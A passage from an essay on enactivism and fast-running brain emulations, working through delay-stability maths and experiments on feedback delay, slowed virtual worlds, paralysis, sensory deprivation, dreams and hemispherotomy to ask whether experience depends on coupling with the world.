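0 < g × d < π/2 (about 1.57)

which is a standard result, stated for instance in *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016).

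The limit is the point at which the hand would swing back and forth for ever, with swings that neither shrink nor grow. Suppose x = cos(ωt), where ω sets how fast the hand swings. Its rate of change is −ω sin(ωt), and the correction is −g cos(ωt − ωd). The two match only if g = ω and the delay is a quarter of a full swing, so that ωd = π/2. Substituting g for ω gives g × d = π/2. With a stronger correction or a longer delay, the hand pushes hardest when it should already be easing off, and each swing is larger than the one before.

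Suppose g = 2 per second and d = 0.2 seconds. Their product is 0.4, well inside the limit, and the hand reaches the cup. Now suppose the mind runs four times faster and also corrects four times faster, so that g = 8, while nerves and muscles stay the same. The product is 1.6 and the loop is unstable. In this idealised case, the swings grow without end. A real arm would reach the end of its travel and shake.

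If the delay also shrinks fourfold, to 0.05 seconds, the product returns to 0.4. In general, a matched world turns g into kg and d into d/k, so k cancels in the product gd. The same cancellation appears in *Delay differential equations for the spatially-resolved simulation of epidemics* (2021), a paper on COVID-19, where the product is the quantity that matters once time is measured in units of the delay. The rescaling result above therefore also requires every delay in the world to shrink by the same factor as the rates increase.

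A fast mind can avoid instability. The limit applies to g measured in clock time, and here g can't go above about 7.9 per second for any k. A mind at k = 1,000 can stay well below that by correcting at the old pace, or by making one movement and waiting to see the result, as human operators do when their feedback comes late. It could also use its spare time to calculate which corrections are already on their way and leave them out of the next one. That takes a good model of its own body, but a mind with a thousand times as long to think about each movement is well placed to build one. It still has to wait for its body and the world to produce the result of each movement.

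### How long the waits are

Other everyday events stretch as the cup's fall did. A metre's fall takes √(2 × 1 / 9.81) seconds, or about 0.45.

| Event | Clock time | Subjective time at k = 4 | At k = 1,000 | At k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of the feedback loop above | 0.2 s | 0.8 s | 200 s | 2.3 days |
| A fall of 1 m | 0.45 s | 1.8 s | 7.5 minutes | 5.2 days |
| A ball bouncing half a metre up and back | 0.64 s | 2.6 s | 10.6 minutes | 7.4 days |
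| A spoken sentence | 3 s | 12 s | 50 minutes | 5 weeks |

At k = 4, life would be awkward but recognisable. At k = 1,000, a mind could think through an entire argument before the person it was talking to finished a sentence.

W. H. Warren's 2006 paper *The dynamics of perception and action* includes the bouncing ball among its tasks and treats agent and environment as coupled both mechanically and through information. A faster mind affects these two couplings differently. It can get more information from each glimpse of the ball, but the racquet and ball still meet only once every 0.64 seconds, because gravity sets that interval.

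Waiting on a slower world does not harm every skill. Buhrmann and colleagues mention that baseball outfielders catch a fly ball by running so that certain patterns in their view stay constant, without needing to predict where the ball will land. An outfielder with a fast mind and ordinary legs could use the same method, and would have hundreds of subjective seconds to notice the pattern slipping. The skills most at risk are those that, like the sweeps of Beer's agent, depend partly on the lag between brain and world.

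### What the equations leave open

None of this tells us whether the changed system has experience, since two pendulums hanging from the same beam also satisfy a pair of coupled equations. In a later essay, *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer grants that describing something as a dynamical system does not by itself amount to a scientific theory of it.

The mathematics doesn't distinguish causal from constitutive dependence. In the first equation, a depends on e through s(e), and it would do so whether the world were part of experience or only its source. The boundary between a and e doesn't help either, because Buhrmann and colleagues treat it as a convention that researchers can choose to suit the problem.

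Suppose we record everything that reaches a brain during an afternoon, then start the same brain from the same state and feed it the recording. If the brain is deterministic, it goes through exactly the same states as before, though nothing it does now affects what it receives. Someone who thinks experience depends only on the brain's states must hold that the second afternoon felt just like the first. Someone who thinks the exchange with the world is part of the experience can deny this, but must then accept that two brains could go through identical states and differ in what they experience.

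The equations imply that a mind at k = 1,000 in an ordinary world passes through the same states as an ordinary mind whose body and surroundings have slowed a thousandfold. Anyone who thinks the ordinary mind would go on having experiences, even as the cup in front of it barely moved and its arm barely responded, must say the same of the fast mind or explain why the speed of the hardware matters in itself.

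## What do people experience when feedback is late or the world is slow?

Researchers have delayed the results of people's movements, slowed down a virtual world around them, and held an image still on the eye so that moving the eye no longer changed it. Nobody has made the larger change of the same kind, slowing a person's body and surroundings a thousandfold, to find out what the person would experience.

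All these people had brains that ran at the ordinary speed, so each experiment only imitates a faster mind. To find out which speed-up factor it imitates, we can compare the lags. Suppose, as before, that one round of feedback takes 0.2 seconds. A fast mind then waits 0.2k subjective seconds. An ordinary person who meets an extra delay of D seconds waits 0.2 + D. The two waits are equal when

k = 1 + D / 0.2

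| What the researchers delayed | Extra delay | Matching k |
|---|---|---|
| A touch on the person's own palm | 0.1 to 0.3 s | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Touch signals in a catching game | 0.25 s | 2.25 |
| A flash after a keypress | 0.1 to 1 s | 1.5 to 6 |
| The picture from a remote-controlled arm | 3.5 s | 18.5 |

The evidence therefore stops below k = 20, and most of it lies below 3.

The formula matches only the delay between an intention and its result. To a mind faster than its world, a falling cup and the hand reaching for it both seem slow, whereas with delayed feedback the cup falls at its usual speed and only the hand seems late. Delay experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to whether an action still feels like one's own, but they exaggerate how much skill a fast mind would lose.

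### Touch that arrives late

Most people can't tickle themselves. Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999) studied why in *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*. People moved one robot arm with the left hand while a second robot touched their right palm. They rated these touches as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than the same touches from a robot they did not control.

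The computer linking the two robots could also delay the touch. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (1999) describe delays of 0, 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds in a related paper, *The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation*. The left hand made the same movement and the same piece of foam touched the right palm each time, so only the delay changed. Ratings of ticklishness rose steadily as the delay grew from 0 to 200 milliseconds. Rotating the direction of the touch by up to 90 degrees from that of the movement had a similar effect. The researchers propose that the brain uses its motor commands to predict when and where a touch will come, and turns down sensations that fit the prediction. A late touch doesn't fit, so the person feels it more strongly.

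So late feedback made the experience more intense, but people lost the sense that they were causing the touch. *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* reports that a delay of only 100 milliseconds is enough for people to attribute the touch to an outside cause. That delay corresponds to k = 1.5, so if a fast mind reacts as these people did, it would start to feel its own hands as somebody else's at quite a modest speed.

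The strangeness of a delay can wear off. In the same paper, people stroked their own forearm through a pair of robots and compared an immediate touch with one that came 150 milliseconds late. After some exposure to the delay, they less often judged the late touch to be the more ticklish, apparently because their predictions had shifted to the new timing.

Researchers still disagree about whether exact prediction is what makes self-touch feel weaker. *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* found that people felt less ticklish when they touched themselves while another person tickled them, which suggests a more general damping during self-touch. The delays still had an effect, but this finding makes it harder to say what a much longer delay would do.

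### Getting used to it

Delay disrupts the sense of agency, the sense that one is causing an action. For example, people may click twice when a slow computer doesn't respond to the first click. But people who live with a delay for a while get used to it and may even stop noticing it, according to *Audiomotor Temporal Recalibration Modulates Decision Criterion of Self-Agency but Not Perceptual Sensitivity*. In that study, adaptation shifted the criterion by which people judged whether they had caused a sound, but didn't change their perceptual sensitivity. Presumably they had become more lenient about what counted as their own action.

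Skill can adapt as well. *Sensorimotor Adaptation to Violations of Temporal Contiguity* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2001) presented evidence that people can adjust to delayed visual feedback, which earlier researchers had failed to find. Subjects practised a simple task with a delay of 200 milliseconds (k = 2). When the delay was removed, their performance collapsed, which suggests that they had learned to expect the delay. Cunningham and colleagues suspected that they had found adaptation where others had not because their task put subjects under time pressure. At least one later attempt to repeat the experiment failed, though a different task did produce an after-effect, so the result is not secure.

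The oddest result concerns the order of events. In *Motor-Sensory Recalibration Leads to an Illusory Reversal of Action and Sensation*, Stetson, Cui and colleagues (2006) asked people to press a key and say whether a flash on a screen came before or after the press. The flash usually came 35 milliseconds after the press in one block of trials, the shortest delay their computer allowed, and 135 milliseconds after it in another. In both blocks, the flash came at an unexpected moment, before or after the press, on the remaining 40% of trials.

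After people adapted to the longer delay, the flash had to come later than before to seem simultaneous with the keypress. The shift averaged 44 milliseconds and went in this direction for 24 of 25 people. People usually said that a flash inside that window came before the keypress, although it came after. The brain seems to assume that the results of an action follow immediately. When they regularly come late, it adjusts its sense of what is immediate, so an unusually prompt result appears to come before the action.

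To check whether people were balancing their answers because most flashes in the delayed block came after the press, Stetson and colleagues asked for judgements only on trials where early and late flashes were equally common. The shift was almost the same, at 41 milliseconds. It was only 16 milliseconds when the key rose by itself to tap a resting finger, so moving oneself seems to matter. *Effect before Cause* reports the same kind of reversal with clicks, after adaptation to a delay of 200 milliseconds.

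An apparent reversal in the order of touch and vision doesn't have to disrupt learning. *Illusory Reversal of Causality between Touch and Vision* (Tanaka, Homma and Imamizu, 2012) found that the illusion changed what people experienced but not how fast they adapted their reaching to prisms that displaced their view.

This kind of adaptation works only for short delays. When Stetson and colleagues injected delays of 250, 500 and 1,000 milliseconds, the average shifts were 30, 13 and −4 milliseconds, none clearly different from zero. They think the brain stops treating a very late event as a result of the action. By the formula above, a one-second delay corresponds to k = 6. At k = 1,000 the gaps are far longer, and nothing in these experiments suggests that people would ever stop noticing them.

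### Agents that could not wait

Delay can also ruin a skill when nothing else about the agent changes. Rohde and Di Paolo (2007) studied this in people and simulated agents in *Adaptation to Sensory Delays*. Twenty blindfolded subjects moved a mouse to get underneath falling objects. Their only cues were taps on the skin when they crossed an object and a sound that indicated its speed. The equipment had an unavoidable lag of 35 milliseconds, and Rohde and Di Paolo added another 250.

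The scores were noisy, and few subjects got worse when the extra delay was removed. But the subjects' movements changed in ways the scores did not reflect. One person began by sweeping quickly back and forth, and ended by drifting slowly to the right and stopping on contact with an object. Both methods caught about the same number of objects.

To make sense of this, Rohde and Di Paolo evolved simulated agents with small neural networks on nearly the same task, some with the extra delay and some without it. Most agents evolved without the delay fell below chance when it was added, because they stopped too late and overshot the object. Most agents evolved with the delay still did well without it. They moved about half as fast as the others when they first met an object (0.014 units per millisecond against 0.025), so a mistimed stop carried them less far off course.

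That suggests an agent can prepare for lag by slowing down. In a further test, Rohde and Di Paolo halved the speed of the agents that had evolved without the delay, and those agents coped with both conditions. But the slower agents were robust partly because the scoring was lenient, counting an object as caught if it landed anywhere near the middle. Under stricter scoring, the slower agents also did worse without the delay. When Rohde and Di Paolo evolved agents under both conditions at once, the agents evolved a fixed compromise, and none adjusted to the delay it met.

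Almost all of these agents worked by reflex. The first contact triggered a stop, and they ignored anything they sensed afterwards. Among the agents evolved without the delay, only one corrected its movements. It turned back after overshooting, used what it sensed to turn again, and still caught a fair number of objects with the delay in place. Such corrections take time, and the fastest objects allowed only a second.

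A late signal and a slow world have different effects. A person with a total lag of 0.45 seconds waits through almost half of a one-second fall. A mind at k = 2.25 also waits 0.45 subjective seconds for feedback, but its fall lasts 2.25 subjective seconds, so it waits through only a fifth, the same fraction as an ordinary person with no added delay. A fast mind would have as much room for correction as we do, and more time to think about how to use it. Beer's agent, which failed when its neurons sped up, is a better warning for fast minds than these agents are.

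### Moving and waiting

In remote operation, the scene mostly stays still while the operator waits, which is much closer to the situation of a fast mind in a quiet room. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965), Ferrell inserted a delay between an operator's controls and a remote arm. Most operators spontaneously began to "move and wait", stopping after each movement until the picture showed its result. Continuous control can break down at delays as short as 0.3 seconds, which corresponds to k = 2.5.

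Ferrell's arm could only grip and move in two directions. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, an MIT thesis supervised by Thomas Sheridan, repeated the test with an arm that copied six movements of the operator's arm and hand. Operators saw the arm on video 3.5 seconds late. For comparison, a signal to the Moon and back through a relay satellite takes five to six seconds. Three operators stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate with a hole in it over a peg.

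They could do all of this by moving and waiting. Black confirmed Ferrell's finding that the total time rises in a straight line with the number of waits, so that roughly

time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × delay

The parts of a task that needed the most precision suffered most, because they needed the most checks. In early trials with longer jobs, such as putting a nut on a bolt, fatigue became the worst problem.

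The same formula suggests what manual work would be like for a fast mind. Suppose a job requires ten waits of 0.2 seconds, each for one round of feedback. The waits total two seconds on the clock, which an observer would hardly notice, but more than half an hour for a mind at k = 1,000. In that time, the mind could plan its next ten moves or think about something else. O'Regan and Noë would presumably say that its handling of the block no longer resembled the give-and-take of seeing and reaching, and was more like sending letters and waiting for replies.

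Ferrell and Black were measuring performance, and nobody asked the operators whether anything seemed to be missing. Presumably the operators still saw the blocks during each wait, so they kept their experience and changed how they acted. They also kept a lot of sensorimotor coupling that the delay didn't affect. Black's operators wore earphones playing white noise and sat behind black drapes, so they had no outside clues about the task, but they could feel their own arms moving without delay, and only the picture was late. A fast mind in an ordinary body would find that its arms, its eyes and even its breathing were late too.

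### A world in slow motion

The study that comes closest to a mismatched world is *The Matrix Has You* (Rietzler, Geiselhart and Rukzio, 2017), which slowed both the surroundings and the person's own visible body. Sixteen people wore virtual reality headsets and played a simple game in which they hit flying bubbles with any part of the body. In slow motion, the bubbles, rain and sounds ran at 0.4 times their normal speed, so the surroundings were as slow as they would be for a mind at k = 2.5.

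In one slow version, the virtual body still followed the player's real movements at full speed. This corresponds to a mind whose body has sped up with it while the rest of the world has not. In the other slow versions, the computer capped how fast the virtual limbs could turn, at about 60 degrees per second for the upper body. That is nearer to a fast mind with an ordinary body, because the arm the player sees lags behind the movement the player is trying to make. Rietzler and colleagues avoided any delay at the start of a movement, since players might have taken it for a fault in the equipment, but a fast mind in an ordinary body would still face that delay.

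When the virtual body was given a speed limit, people began to slow down within about half a second. Their right elbows turned at an average of about 60 degrees per second, compared with about 127 in real time. When only the surroundings were slow, people moved as fast as they did in real time.

Rietzler and colleagues found no drop in presence, the feeling of really being in the virtual place, though with only 16 people they could easily have missed a small one. In most versions players also reported as much control over the virtual body as in real time, but they felt they had lost control in the version where the virtual arm moved more slowly the faster they moved. Opinions of that version varied widely, and players who slowed their own movements tended to like it better. Across all versions, players who felt more in control also tended to report more presence.

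The results on time are shaky. Each game lasted 70 seconds, and the players then estimated how long they had been playing. With everything at normal speed, the median estimate was 1.09 times the true length, or about 76 seconds. Slowing the surroundings alone left it almost unchanged, at 1.07. With the simplest speed limit on the virtual body, it fell to 0.84, or about 59 seconds. So slowing people's own visible movements, not the world, shortened their estimates.

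The estimates varied greatly from person to person. People who move at half speed also do less in 70 seconds, which could by itself shorten their estimates. The players knew the study was about slow motion, but that can't fully explain the result, because slowing the surroundings was just as obvious to them and didn't affect their estimates. They also judged the game's length only after it ended, so their estimates don't tell us how long it felt while they were playing.

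### Images held still on the eye

Of these experiments, only those with stabilised images made something disappear. Even when we stare at a point, our eyes drift slowly and make tiny jumps called microsaccades. In the 1950s, several groups cancelled the effect of these movements by making a picture move along with the eye. *Microsaccades restore the visibility of minute foveal targets* traces research on visual fading back to their work. After a few seconds the picture fades, and the colour or texture around it fills the gap. According to *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in*, if the stabilisation is complete, the picture disappears and never returns.

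When a picture held still on the retina fades, people go on seeing a uniform field where it was. They lose some of the content of vision but not vision itself, so fading doesn't prove that seeing stops when movement no longer changes what the eye receives. A sudden noise can bring the picture back, even though it doesn't restore the link between moving the eye and what the eye receives. Fading is typical of faint, coarse images away from the centre of gaze. In the experiments for *Finely tuned eye movements enhance visual acuity*, nobody reported fading when small, sharp, high-contrast symbols were held still at the centre, although the symbols had to be larger for people to read them.

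How fading would affect a fast mind depends on which cells cause it. *Stimulus-dependent delay of perceptual filling-in by microsaccades* attributes the first stage to neurons that adapt, meaning that they respond less and less to an unchanging input. In a living person, this adaptation takes seconds. In an emulation, the same cells would adapt k times faster by the clock. If the eye or camera still moved at its ordinary pace, it might not refresh the image in time to prevent fading.

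Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that an image fades after three subjective seconds unless a small eye movement refreshes it, and that these movements come every half second. An ordinary person's eye refreshes the image well before it fades. For a mind running k times faster with an ordinary eye, the movements come every 0.5k subjective seconds, which is longer than three seconds once k is above 6. At k = 1,000, they come more than eight subjective minutes apart. A faint shape at the edge of the fast mind's vision might then fade between movements, even without an experimenter stabilising the image on the retina.

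If living eyes were connected to a fast brain, the outcome would depend on how much of the fading happens in the retina. Some of it clearly does. In *Subretinal electronic chips allow blind patients to read letters*, implants stimulated one spot on the patients' retinas with electrical pulses. What the patients saw faded after about 15 seconds at 0.3 pulses per second, 2 seconds at 2 pulses per second, and half a second at 10 pulses per second. Each time, that was four or five pulses, so the fading tracked the number of pulses much more closely than the time elapsed. In rabbits, retinal cells also respond less to a second or third pulse. A living retina would keep adapting at its usual pace, and normal eye movements would keep refreshing it. But fading can also carry over from one eye to the other, which suggests that the cortex contributes, and that part would speed up with the brain.

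The fading would be fairly easy to fix in an emulation with a camera. Its engineers could shift the picture slightly, thousands of times a second, before it reached the simulated cells. The input would then change often enough to stop those cells from adapting, even though the emulation was not moving its eye and the room was no faster. If that kept the picture visible, the fading would have been caused by a lack of change in the input, and would not support the idea that the perceiver has to produce the change by moving.

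## Does experience continue when contact with the world is cut off?

The people in the delay and slow-motion experiments could still interact with the world, even if the results of their movements reached them late. Enactivism faces a harder test when a person can't sense the world, can't act on it, or can do neither. These cases also matter for fast minds, because the faster a mind runs in an ordinary world, the longer it has to continue on its own between outside events.

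### Awake and unable to move

When doctors began using a purified form of curare, a South American arrow poison, to relax patients' muscles during surgery, some suspected that it also dulled the mind. The anaesthetist Scott Smith volunteered to test this, and he and his colleagues published the result in 1947. They injected him with the drug until he could not move or breathe, and pumped air into his lungs. Afterwards he said he had been awake the whole time, and he could describe what people had said and done around him.

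Paralysis breaks only half of the coupling between brain and world. In the two equations for that coupling, Smith had lost the effect of m(a), the commands to his muscles, but he still had s(e), the signals from his senses. His report is hard to reconcile with O'Regan and Noë's stricter view that an animal sees only while it is exploring, but it fits their later concession that a paralysed person can see by using what she already knows about moving.

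When volunteers with paralysed eye muscles tried to look to one side, the whole scene seemed to jump that way, although neither their eyes nor the scene had moved. A sensorimotor theorist can fairly claim this as evidence that expectations about movement shape vision, but here the expectations changed what the volunteers saw without any movement.

Smith's paralysis was brief, but people with locked-in syndrome live with something close to it for years, usually after a brainstem stroke cuts the paths from the brain to the muscles. Most can still blink and move their eyes up and down, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid. In a 2011 survey led by Marie-Aurélie Bruno, 47 of 65 locked-in patients described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy. They were members of a patients' association who chose to reply, so the proportion may not hold for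 other patients, but all 65 were plainly having experiences.

A few patients lose even their eye movements. In 2022, Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues described one such man, with motor neurone disease, who learned to spell out sentences by raising and lowering the activity of cells in his motor cortex, guided by a tone that followed their firing. The electrodes gave him a new loop of action and sensation, so his sentences don't directly show what his life was like without one, but it would be strange to suppose that the electrodes made him conscious.

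### An input that never changes

In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal paid students to lie on a bed in a small lit room with as little as possible to perceive. Translucent goggles let in light but no shapes, cardboard cuffs and gloves limited touch, and a steady hum covered other sounds. The students found it hard to concentrate, and few stayed more than two or three days. Many began to hallucinate. Some saw dots or patterns like wallpaper, and one saw a procession of squirrels marching across snow with sacks over their shoulders.

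This is the nearest human case to the constant signal that a very fast mind would get from an ordinary room. The students' experience did not fade as their input became less varied, and their brains seem to have supplied some variety of their own. But they were uncomfortable, and a mind running at k = 1,000 would go through three subjective days in a little over four minutes. The comparison is a worst case for the fast mind, since a real room has plenty of detail and the mind could look around it, though very slowly. The students weren't fully cut off either, since they could shift about and feel the bed.

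Barandiaran makes a stronger claim about isolation in *Pushing the accelerator on enactive perception*, defending enactivism partly by asserting that long-term sensorimotor deprivation amounts to "mental death". The research he cites for this concerns solitary confinement and survivors of severe trauma who describe feeling mentally dead. But these people still have experiences, though terrible ones.

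### Dreaming

Dreams are the best evidence that experience doesn't require present coupling with the world. During rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when people have most of their vivid dreams, the brainstem paralyses most of the body and little sensory input gets through. Yet dreamers still experience walking, talking and being frightened.

Enactivists can reply that dreamers learned all this while awake. That seems right, and it explains why O'Regan and Noë could accept that brain activity is enough for a dream. But it means only that the world helped cause the dream in the past, which doesn't show that the world is part of experience itself.

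A better reply is that sleep does not disconnect the brain from the body. The biologist Diego Cosmelli and the philosopher Evan Thompson stress how much the brain relies on signals from inside the body. Blood pressure and the weight of the organs in the abdomen, for example, contribute to our sense of which way is up. A sleeper's heart, lungs and gut keep working, so dreaming doesn't show that a brain could have experiences on its own.

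But this is an argument that the brain must be coupled to the body, not that it must sense and act on a world. Needing that bodily coupling would also be a problem for fast brains in ordinary bodies, even during sleep. At k = 1,000, a heart that beats once a second would beat about once every 17 subjective minutes.

Enactivists also point out that dreams are unlike waking perception. On Noë's account, contact with the world keeps visual experience stable, so dreams, which lack that contact, should be less stable. Dream reports support this. *Time for actions in lucid dreams* (Erlacher, Schädlich and colleagues, 2014) includes a report from one dreamer who was standing by water that disappeared, then in a blur, then in a bright garden. Another was discussing nightmares and was suddenly back at a party.

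But the sleeping brain also works differently from the waking one, which could explain the instability just as well. Separating the two explanations would require studying a waking brain cut off from the world. The McGill students are the closest case, and their images also came and went.

Clark (2009), in *Spreading the Joy?*, argues that dreams count less against enactivism about waking life than people often assume, though he thinks consciousness is probably all in the head. Some of our experiences don't involve the brain's hearing areas, he points out, but it would be silly to conclude that none do. In the same way, a dream of a cup might need only a brain, while seeing a real cup takes both the brain and the cup. Dreams still shift the burden of argument, because if a brain can produce something much like seeing a cup without any cup, we need some reason to think that the real cup adds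 more than a signal.

### How long a dreamed walk takes

Dreams also offer a rare check on whether experience has its own pace, because a dreamed walk involves no physical legs, floor or gravity. Erlacher and colleagues worked with lucid dreamers, who know they are dreaming and can carry out a plan. The eye muscles still work in REM sleep, so the sleepers could mark the start and end of each task by looking left, right, left, right, and electrodes near the eyes recorded the movements.

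| Task | People | Time awake | Time in a lucid dream | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting to 10, then 20, then 30 | 5 | 50.3 s | 64.0 s | 27% longer |
| Walking 10, then 20, then 30 steps | 7 | 37.7 s | 57.5 s | 52% longer |
| A short gymnastic routine | 8 | 6.6 s | 8.1 s | 23% longer |

The difference for counting could be due to chance, and an earlier experiment by Stephen LaBerge found that counting to ten took about as long in a lucid dream as awake. The differences for walking and gymnastics are statistically significant, but the groups were very small. The team also discarded 16 of its 37 recorded dreams for departing from the plan. In one of them, a gymnast complained that a forward roll "lasted almost eternally", and the routine took 14.8 seconds instead of 5.6. Leaving out such dreams may make the timing of dreamed actions look closer to waking timing than it is.

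Within each dream the proportions held up. Twenty steps took roughly twice as long as ten, just as they do awake.

If the sleeping brain simply ran slower than the waking one, every task would take longer by the same factor. The averages imply a k of 0.79 for counting, 0.66 for walking and 0.81 for gymnastics, but the groups were too small to show whether these values really differ. Erlacher and colleagues suggest that dreamed movements might take longer because the muscles send no feedback, or because the brain processes things more slowly in REM sleep. In rats, patterns of brain activity from a waking task reappear during REM sleep about 1.4 times more slowly on average.

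Whichever is right, the dreamer doesn't wait for a real foot to land. The brain sets the dream's pace, which it presumably learned by walking in a world with gravity. If the same brain ran at k = 1,000, the 57.5-second walk would take about 0.06 seconds, because nothing outside the brain would slow it down. So an emulation with no input could still have dreamlike experience at its own pace, if emulations can have experience at all.

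These timings don't measure how long the walk felt. When researchers woke sleepers after either 5 or 15 minutes of REM sleep, the sleepers correctly judged which it had been 92 times out of 111. This suggests that dream time usually stays close to clock time. But one study found that in bizarre or very emotional dreams, time could seem to run 2 to 100 times faster.

### Cortex with nothing to connect to

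A dreamer's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, still receives signals from the brainstem and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. An operation called hemispherotomy cuts off even these signals. Surgeons use it to treat some children with severe epilepsy that drugs can't control. It disconnects the diseased part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain but leaves the tissue in the skull with its blood supply intact. The child lives with the other hemisphere, while the isolated one can't move anything and receives nothing from the senses, except sometimes from smell.

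The philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini have asked whether such tissue could be an "island of awareness", with experiences it cannot express. Early brain scans made that look possible. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) reported scans of two children in whom the isolated hemisphere still had organised networks of activity, though its blood flow was low. A computer program trained on patients with brain injuries classed the pattern as a minimally conscious state. A later study of more patients also found the usual networks. But similar networks can persist in coma and under general anaesthesia, so finding them is weak evidence of experience.

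Electrical recordings give a different picture. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) reports scalp recordings from ten awake children before and after surgery, which isolated a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large part of one in the other three. The team measured how steeply the strength of the signal falls from slow rhythms to fast ones. The fall is gentle in awake people and steep in deep sleep, under deep anaesthesia and in the vegetative state.

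After the operation, the connected side of each child's brain looked awake, and some of the children were watching cartoons during the recordings. The isolated side produced large slow waves, about one a second. Its signal power fell with increasing frequency as steeply as it does in the deeper stages of non-REM sleep, judging by recordings of 44 healthy children napping. The same pattern appeared in recordings made up to nearly three years after surgery.

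Colombo and colleagues conclude, provisionally, that the isolated cortex has reduced awareness or none. Slow waves don't rule out experience, since people sometimes report dreams after waking from deep sleep. The tissue was also diseased before surgery, when its activity already resembled light sleep more than the healthy side's did.

The isolated hemisphere apparently has little or no experience, and its loss of arousal is a likelier explanation than the loss of sensorimotor coupling that an enactivist might point to. The surgery cut the hemisphere off from the world, but also from the brainstem and thalamus, which keep the cortex awake. Dreamers keep those links and have vivid experiences with little contact with the world. An emulation of a whole brain would include the brainstem and thalamus, so without input it would be more like a dreamer than like an isolated hemisphere.

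### What might still need the world

Dreams are strong evidence against the claim that all experience needs present sensorimotor coupling. Someone could defend the claim by counting heartbeat and breathing as coupling, but it would then no longer be about sensing and acting in a world.

The claim that normal perception needs current coupling to the world is safer, partly because it is nearly true by definition, since nobody calls it seeing a cup when there is no cup. The more interesting version is that waking experience has a steadiness and detail that only a responsive world can provide. Unstable dreams and the images that the McGill students saw are consistent with this, but neither shows whether the world is part of the experience or a very effective cause of it.

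Experimental evidence supports the weaker claim that animals need coupling to develop the ability to perceive. In an experiment published in 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs. One kitten in each pair could walk, and an apparatus carried the other along with it, so both saw much the same things. The researchers later placed the kittens at the edge of a drop covered with glass. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, and the passive ones went straight over it.

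In a 2006 critique of Noë's book, the philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that the passive kitten simply lacked experience of walking near edges. Barandiaran replies that the active kitten had no such experience either. He adds that later researchers damaged the muscles that move kittens' eyes in particular directions, and found that the kittens' brain cells did not respond to some visual features.

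Prinz also noted that infants whose muscles have wasted away still come to understand visual space. Barandiaran answers that these infants can move their eyes and heads, which may be all the practice vision needs. But he grants that this doesn't settle what an adult needs from moment to moment, because a developing brain may need things that it can do without later.

An emulation copied from an adult would already be developed, but one copied from a newborn would still have to develop by acting in the world. If learning to see takes a year of looking and reaching, and the infant's body moves at ordinary speed, then at k = 1,000 doing so would take a thousand subjective years.

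### Prinz and the played-back signal

Prinz argued more generally that even if people can't have some experiences without contact with the world, this shows only that the brain needs outside stimulation to get into certain states. That would make the world a cause of those experiences. To show that the world is part of experience, he said, Noë would have to show that experience changes when the environment changes but the brain stays the same.

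Barandiaran answers that it makes no sense to keep a brain fixed, because a brain with no activity is dead. That seems to miss the point, because Prinz needs only two brains that go through the same sequence of states in different surroundings.

Barandiaran has a better reply. He describes a simulation of a very simple agent that steers towards a light. Its whole "brain" is one changing number, the relative timing of two rhythms. The modellers recorded the agent's input while it moved freely, then played the recording to an identical agent that could not move. The immobile agent's internal activity was qualitatively different, although its input had the same structure.

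A recording should take an identical brain through identical states, as in the replayed afternoon, so something else must have differed between the two runs, most likely the starting state or some noise. The result still matters, because the freely moving agent's actions keep adjusting its input to what its brain is doing. A recording can't make those adjustments, so a small difference at the start can grow. Live coupling may therefore be what keeps a brain in the patterns it uses for perceiving.

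Prinz could accept all of this and still say that coupling is only a cause of experience. The model shows how hard it might be to keep a brain in its normal states without a responsive world, but not that two brains in the same states could have different experiences. The practical lesson for a fast mind is about the same on either view. If engineers make up for a slow world by playing the mind recordings at its own speed, its brain may not work normally.

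Barandiaran concedes that Prinz is right to urge caution about enactivism. However long perceivers look, they always experience more than they are in contact with, such as the back of a jug. If knowing how the jug would look from behind is part of seeing it, he argues, that knowledge must have some basis in the brain. He proposes loops between the areas that prepare movements and the areas that receive sensory signals. These loops would let a brain run through possible movements without making them. Because the loops lie inside the skull, they would speed up with the rest of the brain.

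### Clark's argument from timing

Philosophers who side with Prinz still need a reason to draw the boundary of experience at the edge of the brain and not further out. Clark offers one. He can't simply assume that the mind ends at the skull, because he helped invent the idea that notebooks can be part of a person's mind.

He begins with the strongest case for the other side. Brain, body and world influence one another so continuously that it's hard to treat any of them separately. Some experiences may also require a particular sequence of brain states that only real engagement with the world can produce. Noë suggests, for instance, that perhaps the only biologically possible way to produce the taste of a sip of wine is to roll a liquid over the tongue. In that case, he says, the liquid, the tongue and the rolling would all be part of the physical basis of the taste.

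Clark replies that something can drive a process without being part of it. A television picture changes from moment to moment with the incoming signal, but the transmitter is not part of the machinery in the set that makes the picture. He admits that this only produces a stalemate, since an enactivist can ask why we should count only the machinery inside the set. He also rejects the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment, because a vat that does everything a body and world would do may just be a substitute for them.

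Clark tries to break the stalemate with an argument about speed. The philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith had observed that bodies are slow to respond because they have mass. They act as a low-pass filter, letting slow changes through and blocking fast ones. Signals between brain areas are not filtered this way.

Several theories hold that consciousness requires distant groups of neurons to fire together with a precision of about a millisecond, perhaps to bind the colour, shape and movement of a thing into one percept. If so, muscles and eyeballs are much too slow to be part of the process that produces experience, though they can supply input to it.

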